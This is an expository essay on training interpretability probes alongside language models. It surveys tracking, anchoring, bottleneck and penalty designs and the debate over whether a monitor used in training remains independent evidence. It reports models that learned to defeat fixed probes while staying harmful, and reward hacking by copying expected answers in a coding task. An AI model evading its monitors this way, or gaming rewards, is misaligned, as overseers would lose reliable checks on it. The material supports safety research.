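Refitting and realignment repair a monitor after the model has changed, whereas training the two together is meant to keep them matched throughout. "Co-training" can mean several designs, which differ in how the monitor's readings affect the model.

In the table below, L is the model's ordinary loss and E is the monitor's classification error on labelled examples. The monitor's current score for a text is s, and its score for the same text before training was s₀. The positive numbers α and λ weight the added terms.

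| Design | What the model's training lowers | What happens to the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | L | Regular updates lower E |
| Anchoring | L + α\|s − s₀\| | It stays fixed |
| Penalty | L + λs | It stays fixed, or regular updates lower E |
| Bottleneck | L + λE, with the output computed only from the monitored variables | It is part of the model |

### Tracking the model

In the tracking design, the model trains as usual, and the monitor periodically takes some training steps on the model's current activations. The monitor's readings have no effect on the model, so nothing in training encourages the model to change them.

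Training the monitor alongside the model amounts to frequent refitting, and it depends on labels in the same way. Each update can be small if the last one was recent, as with the simulated readout of the mouse's position. The probes in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* failed within 1,500 steps, so they would need updating much more often than every 1,500 steps. Each update also requires running labelled examples through the model again, which can take far more compute than fitting the probe.

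### Keeping the direction in place

Anchoring instead keeps the monitor fixed and trains the model to preserve what the monitor reads. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) used it to stop fine-tuning from weakening a model's refusals. They fine-tuned three chat models on about 17,000 examples of reasoning and general conversation. In all three, the direction from the average activation on harmless prompts to the average on malicious prompts drifted, most sharply during the first pass through the data.

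To limit this drift, they recorded how far each training example's activations extended along the original direction and penalised any change:

loss = L + α Σ |r·h − r·h₀|

Here r is the refusal direction, h₀ and h are the original and current activations, and the sum covers every layer and every token the model is learning to write. With the probe weights used earlier, w = (1, −1), a code could move from (3, 1) to (4, 2) without a penalty because w·h stays at 2. A move to (3, 2) would add a penalty of α because w·h falls to 1. The model can therefore change its code freely in directions that the monitor does not read.

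A weak constraint throughout training helped, and a strong one helped more but reduced how much the models learned from the new data. Holding an old representation in place had similarly hampered new learning in the continual-learning experiments. The researchers then tried a strong constraint at the start, followed by ordinary training. The table shows how often attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded.

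| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weak constraint throughout | Strong constraint at the start | Strong start plus 1,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6% | 61% | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6% | 71% | 63% | 38% | 9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 19% | 69% | 36% | 34% | 18% |

The versions in the last column scored within about one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. The safety examples account for part of the drop in the success rate. On Llama-2, they lowered it to 35% without any constraint, and on Llama-3, a competing method combined with them reached 11%.

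Du, Fan and colleagues measured refusals and the angle of a newly computed direction, but did not test a fixed probe. Their penalty applies to the same quantity that a linear probe computes, so it should help preserve a monitor's threshold as well as its ranking, at least on text like the training examples. Nearly all of those examples were harmless, which is one reason the researchers added the safety examples. Like realignment, anchoring preserves only the distinction that the old direction captured.

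### Computing the answer from the monitored variables

A bottleneck removes the gap between the monitor and the model's own readouts by making the model answer from the same concepts that the monitor reads. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained image classifiers to predict named concepts first, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then to predict the species from those concepts alone. Because a mistake about a concept can lead to a mistake in the answer, the task's error signal helps keep the concepts readable, as it does for the input to any later layer.

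The weakness is that a variable can leak information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose a variable between 0 and 1 stands for "this request concerns weapons", and the network sets it to 0.90 for questions about the history of weapons and 0.96 for requests to build one. Someone reading the variable sees "yes" both times, but the next layer can use the small difference to produce very different answers. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that concept values can carry such extra information. The monitor would then report the named concept correctly but miss part of what determines the output.

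Rounding each value to 0 or 1 would prevent this particular leak. It would also make the network less accurate if the answer depends on something missing from the list of concepts. A bird guide can list most of the features that matter, but nobody has such a list for everything a language model discusses. Adding unlabelled variables would restore the missing information but also let the network bypass the monitored ones.

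### Training the model to lower the score

In the penalty design, a developer changes a model's behaviour by training it to produce text that the monitoring probe scores as harmless or honest. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested this on three models. Two of them complied with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals the researchers had removed, and Mistral 7B, which had no built-in moderation. The third was Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model that they trained to be more honest.

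At each step the model wrote answers to a batch of 16 prompts, and one or more probes scored every token. The training loss was

loss = average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ) + β × KL

where zₖ is the score from probe k, and a positive score means harmful or dishonest. A token with a score of 2.5 adds 3.5 to the sum, one with a score of −0.5 adds 0.5, and one with a score of −1 or less adds nothing. The KL term measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary instructions have moved from those of the original model, and β sets its weight. It discourages the model from lowering the probe scores by becoming worse at everything.

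The researchers either kept the probes fixed or updated them after every model training step, using the same labelled examples each time. For harmfulness, these examples were 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers.

With fixed probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness (on a scale from 0 to 1) stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. A developer watching only the training loss would have thought the method had succeeded. With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially. Fitting new probes from scratch after every step worked about as well as continuing from the old weights, so the benefit seems to come from keeping the probes fitted to the model's current representations.

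Qwen's honesty also improved on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its stated beliefs. Its score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, 0.70 with a set of 16 non-linear probes, and 0.75 with a set of linear ones. The gains are large, but the test had only 100 prompts, so each score has a standard error of 4 or 5 percentage points. The researchers also chose which training step to report by its score on the same prompts, which probably inflates the results somewhat.

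An earlier conference abstract, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, reports the same pattern for fixed and updated probes. It adds little independent support because its design is so similar that it probably describes an earlier stage of the same work.

#### What the models wrote instead

Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the models' answers, so refusals do not explain the fall in the harmfulness score. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama said that a "bomb" in cooking is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked like compliance but contained nothing usable.

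Many answers, particularly from Mistral, were incoherent. One trained model, asked for a strategy for posting fake customer reviews, wrote an introductory sentence and then counted from 1 to 61. The probe loss does not measure answer quality, so a string of numbers satisfies it as well as a polite refusal does. The low harmfulness scores therefore overstate how well the models learned to handle such requests. The trained models' scores on ordinary tasks stayed within 5% of the original. The honesty training did not cause the same problem. Qwen's answers stayed coherent, and it challenged false premises it had previously accepted.

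The lack of refusals may have made the trained models less vulnerable to attempts to remove refusals. When the researchers tried this, the models' harmfulness changed by between −0.03 and +0.07, while the standard Llama assistant's rose from 0.09 to 0.76. The trained models also held up fairly well against two kinds of jailbreak, although nobody had adapted those attacks to this form of training.

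#### What a fresh probe could still read

In models trained against updated probes, newly fitted linear probes detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. For dishonesty, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Harmfulness also stayed readable after training against fixed probes. Training therefore did not remove the distinction from the activations, even when it made the original probe useless.

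This is good evidence that the models still recognised harmful and dishonest text. It is weaker evidence that a monitor would catch those models misbehaving, because the main test used existing answers from the datasets. A model could represent harm clearly in somebody else's text and differently in its own. On MASK, where the behaviour had changed most, fresh probes reached only 0.72 and 0.69, compared with 0.73 on the original model. The training had therefore done little damage, but probes had not worked very well on MASK before it either.

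The training was also short, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. With 16 prompts per step, the harmfulness runs used about 800 answers. The researchers leave open whether the method would work under stronger optimisation.

### A score as a loss and as a reward

In the experiments above, training backpropagated through the probe. For a linear probe, the gradient of the score with respect to the code is w. Subtracting half of w = (1, −1) from the code (3, 1) gives (2.5, 1.5) and lowers the score from 2.5 to 1.5. Training can make such a change whether or not the model's output changes.

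Reinforcement learning usually treats the probe score as a number attached to a finished answer. Suppose the reward is the task reward minus the probe score, and two answers to the same prompt both get a task reward of 1. Answer A has a probe score of 0.8 and answer B has 0.2, so their rewards are 0.2 and 0.8. The average is 0.5, so training makes A less likely and B more likely. In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues prove that the gradient in standard methods of this kind has no term that passes through the probe. Training therefore doesn't directly push the model to write the same answer with different activations, although its activations can still change as a side effect.

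Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested two ways of using a probe to train Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. The first included a fixed probe's estimate that the text was toxic in the loss while the model trained on toxic comments. In the second, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and preference training used the replies that the probe scored as most and least toxic. No gradient passed through the probe in the second method.

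Ordinary training raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and adding the penalty only limited the rise to 35%, a difference of three replies in a test of 100. The probes used in training had an AUROC of 0.942 to 0.958 afterwards, slightly below the 0.974 they reached without the penalty. Preference training lowered toxicity from 23% to 14% with one probe and to 15% with ten, and those probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.977. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training the model to favor replies that the probe rates better helps preserve the features that the probe uses. They ran each experiment only once and warn that the results are noisy.

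Models trained against a detector sometimes learn to avoid its penalty while keeping the behaviour it was meant to catch. Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe's score to lower the reward in a coding task that a model could pass by copying the expected answer. Strong penalties for the probe score and for departing from the original model made honest solutions much more likely. When these penalties were strong enough, the models passed as many tests as models trained with no incentive to cheat.

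#### Whose activations the probe reads

A probe used as a reward can read a model other than the one being trained. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims, the model retracted or corrected them, and other probes graded the result. With the flagging probes running, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original.

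The grading probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. Because the score depends on h₀, which training cannot change, representational drift in the trained model cannot make these probes stale. However, the probes only have access to what the trained model writes. This makes them closer to a well-informed text grader than to a monitor of the model's internal state, and they could not detect a belief or intention that left no trace in the text.

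The researchers also found that the probes still worked as monitors on the trained model. Admitting uncertainty is an easy way for a model to earn this reward, so the training may have put little pressure on its representations to change.

### Does the monitor remain independent evidence?

The main objection to training the monitor and the model together is that a monitor used in training can no longer serve as a check on the trained model. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made this case in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He argues that a model should be trained only on its final output, never on its method of reaching that output or on the output of a tool that inspects that method. People need the tool to detect misbehavior, and training against it teaches the model to defeat it.

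The argument does not require a model that wants to deceive anyone. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous habit. A monitor that played no part in training would catch the habit 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. If it stays silent, the chance of the habit falls to

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%.

If the developer then trains the model until this same monitor stops flagging the habit, the monitor's output can't be used to determine whether training removed the habit or only kept the monitor from detecting it.

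Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that the rule against training on internal readings should not be treated as a ban on research. He points out that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Developers already train on a model's visible behaviour, which they also use to judge it, and he sees no reason in principle to rule out internal readings. Whether training ruins those readings is a question for experiments. Internal readings may also make some goals easier to specify, such as that a model should do the right thing for reasons other than knowing that someone is watching.

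Nanda also doubts that there is much to protect yet. He does not know of a lie detector he trusts, and he regards the use of interpretability in developers' safety reports as experimental. He doubts that leading developers will adopt such training soon, because it would complicate their systems. A commenter replied that the change would take a few days' work.

A more serious reply in the same discussion is that if developers train on a model's activations and the bad signs disappear, they have no deeper level left to inspect. If they train on behaviour instead, they can still inspect the model's written reasoning, and then its activations. The answer given in the discussion is that "internals" covers many tools, and a non-linear probe, or a probe for another concept, might still work when one linear probe fails.

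That answer is somewhat persuasive, but it makes independence a matter of degree. Two linear probes for the same property, fitted to the same layer with similar examples, are poor checks on each other. A newly fitted probe is a better check than the one used in training, and one that uses another method and other examples is probably better still. Nobody knows how different two monitors have to be for one to be a reliable check on the other.

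#### Updated probes and Nanda's worry

Nanda is more worried about probes that developers retrain regularly than about fixed ones. He expects that after a model is trained against a fixed probe, developers could probably fit a new one. He thinks repeatedly retraining the probe would pressure the model to become hard to probe at all, but would probably also make the training more effective.

The harmfulness experiments support his view about effectiveness, since only the updated probes changed behaviour much. They don't support his worry, at least over 50 steps. But when the researchers fitted new probes from scratch after every step, some later layers became harder to read. That could be an early sign of the problem he fears, or a harmless by-product of changing what the model writes.

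There is a similar disagreement about using probe scores as rewards. Nanda is less concerned about training on a probe score when no gradient passes through the probe. A commenter expected the reverse, arguing that backpropagating through one probe mostly defeats that particular probe, whereas what a model learns from a reward might carry over to others. Wehner and Fritz's experiments slightly favour Nanda's view, but one run of each method on a very small model is too little evidence to settle the question.

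#### Monitors kept out of training

The usual safeguard is to keep some monitors out of training and use them only for testing. These monitors must still be accurate when training ends, and the experiments show that they may not be.

Wehner and Fritz kept two probes out of training. These held-out probes had an AUROC of 0.938 after preference training with one probe and 0.994 after training with ten. Their AUROC was lowest, at 0.866, when an ordinary text classifier chose the examples instead of probes. Even newly fitted probes reached only 0.770 on that model. That model wrote fewer toxic replies than the others, which left fewer examples for fitting and testing probes, so part of the difference may come from the measurement.

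Taufeeque and colleagues found a larger drop in probe performance in the coding task. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66 during ordinary reinforcement learning, with no penalty on any probe. Adding a penalty did not increase the drift. A new probe trained on the task itself still separated honest solutions from copied answers perfectly.

A developer can follow Mowshowitz's rule strictly and still end up with a stale monitor, because the rule prevents training from optimising against the monitor but doesn't address drift in the model's representations.

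### When adaptation makes a worse overseer

Co-adaptation helps an internal readout because training adjusts both the readout and the code it reads to lower the same loss. The monkeys also had a reason to make the fixed decoder work.

In the penalty design, the monitor and the model are not trained toward a common goal. Suppose a harmful answer scores 2.5 and a harmless one scores 1.0. Training the monitor pushes the first score up and the second down, while training the model pushes both down. These goals conflict on every harmful answer the model still writes, and the conflict ends well only if the model stops writing them. The experiments with updated probes suggest that the model can stop, but those with fixed probes show that it might not.

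A developer could remove the conflict by training the model to lower the monitor's error E, which rewards the model for keeping harmful and harmless text apart. This co-adaptation might well keep the probe accurate on the labelled examples. But a monitor needs to catch the model's errors, including those caused by a faulty training signal. In the coding task, passing the tests was a faulty sign of good work, and later layers that adapt to that signal become better at exploiting the fault. If the monitor's labels also came from the tests, the monitor would learn to treat copied answers as good work and would not flag them.

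An overseer needs to keep up with the model's changing representations without adopting the model's standard of success. Labels from a separate source can make this possible, to the extent that people can judge the examples. Tracking is the most natural design for this, because the monitor follows the representations and the model never learns from the monitor's score.

#### Readings that training cannot directly change

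Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, agrees with Mowshowitz about language models but describes a possible exception in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system reads something from a person's learned picture of the world, so the brain already trains on its own internal readings.

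In his simplified account, beliefs and desires are separate, so failed predictions change beliefs and rewards change desires. A person who hates the thought that a friend is suffering therefore does not automatically stop believing it. The reward depends on the belief but does not directly change it, so this kind of training does not directly corrupt the reading. A language model lacks this separation because the same gradient can change any of its weights.

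The frozen copy in *Features as Rewards* does something similar more crudely, since the reward cannot change the activations that the probes read. Byrnes later added a qualification that applies to both methods. If the system finds a bad plan by chance and the plan raises no alarm, the reward can still make the system repeat it. He thinks the approach is worth studying and accepts that it may not work.

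#### Transparency that survives training

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), Evan Hubinger distinguishes tools that work when people only inspect a model from tools he calls robust to training, which keep giving correct answers even when developers train directly on their output. The penalty design would ultimately need a tool that is robust to training, and a tool that works for inspection can easily fail to be.

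By this standard, the fixed probes in the harmfulness experiments failed within 50 steps. Fitting a new linear probe to labelled examples did better, because it still produced an accurate probe after the model had trained against earlier ones. However, the test was mild, using models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and properties that people could label. A stronger test would train the model for thousands of steps while it gains new abilities, then check fresh probes on misconduct that the model itself produced and that the researchers could verify by other means.
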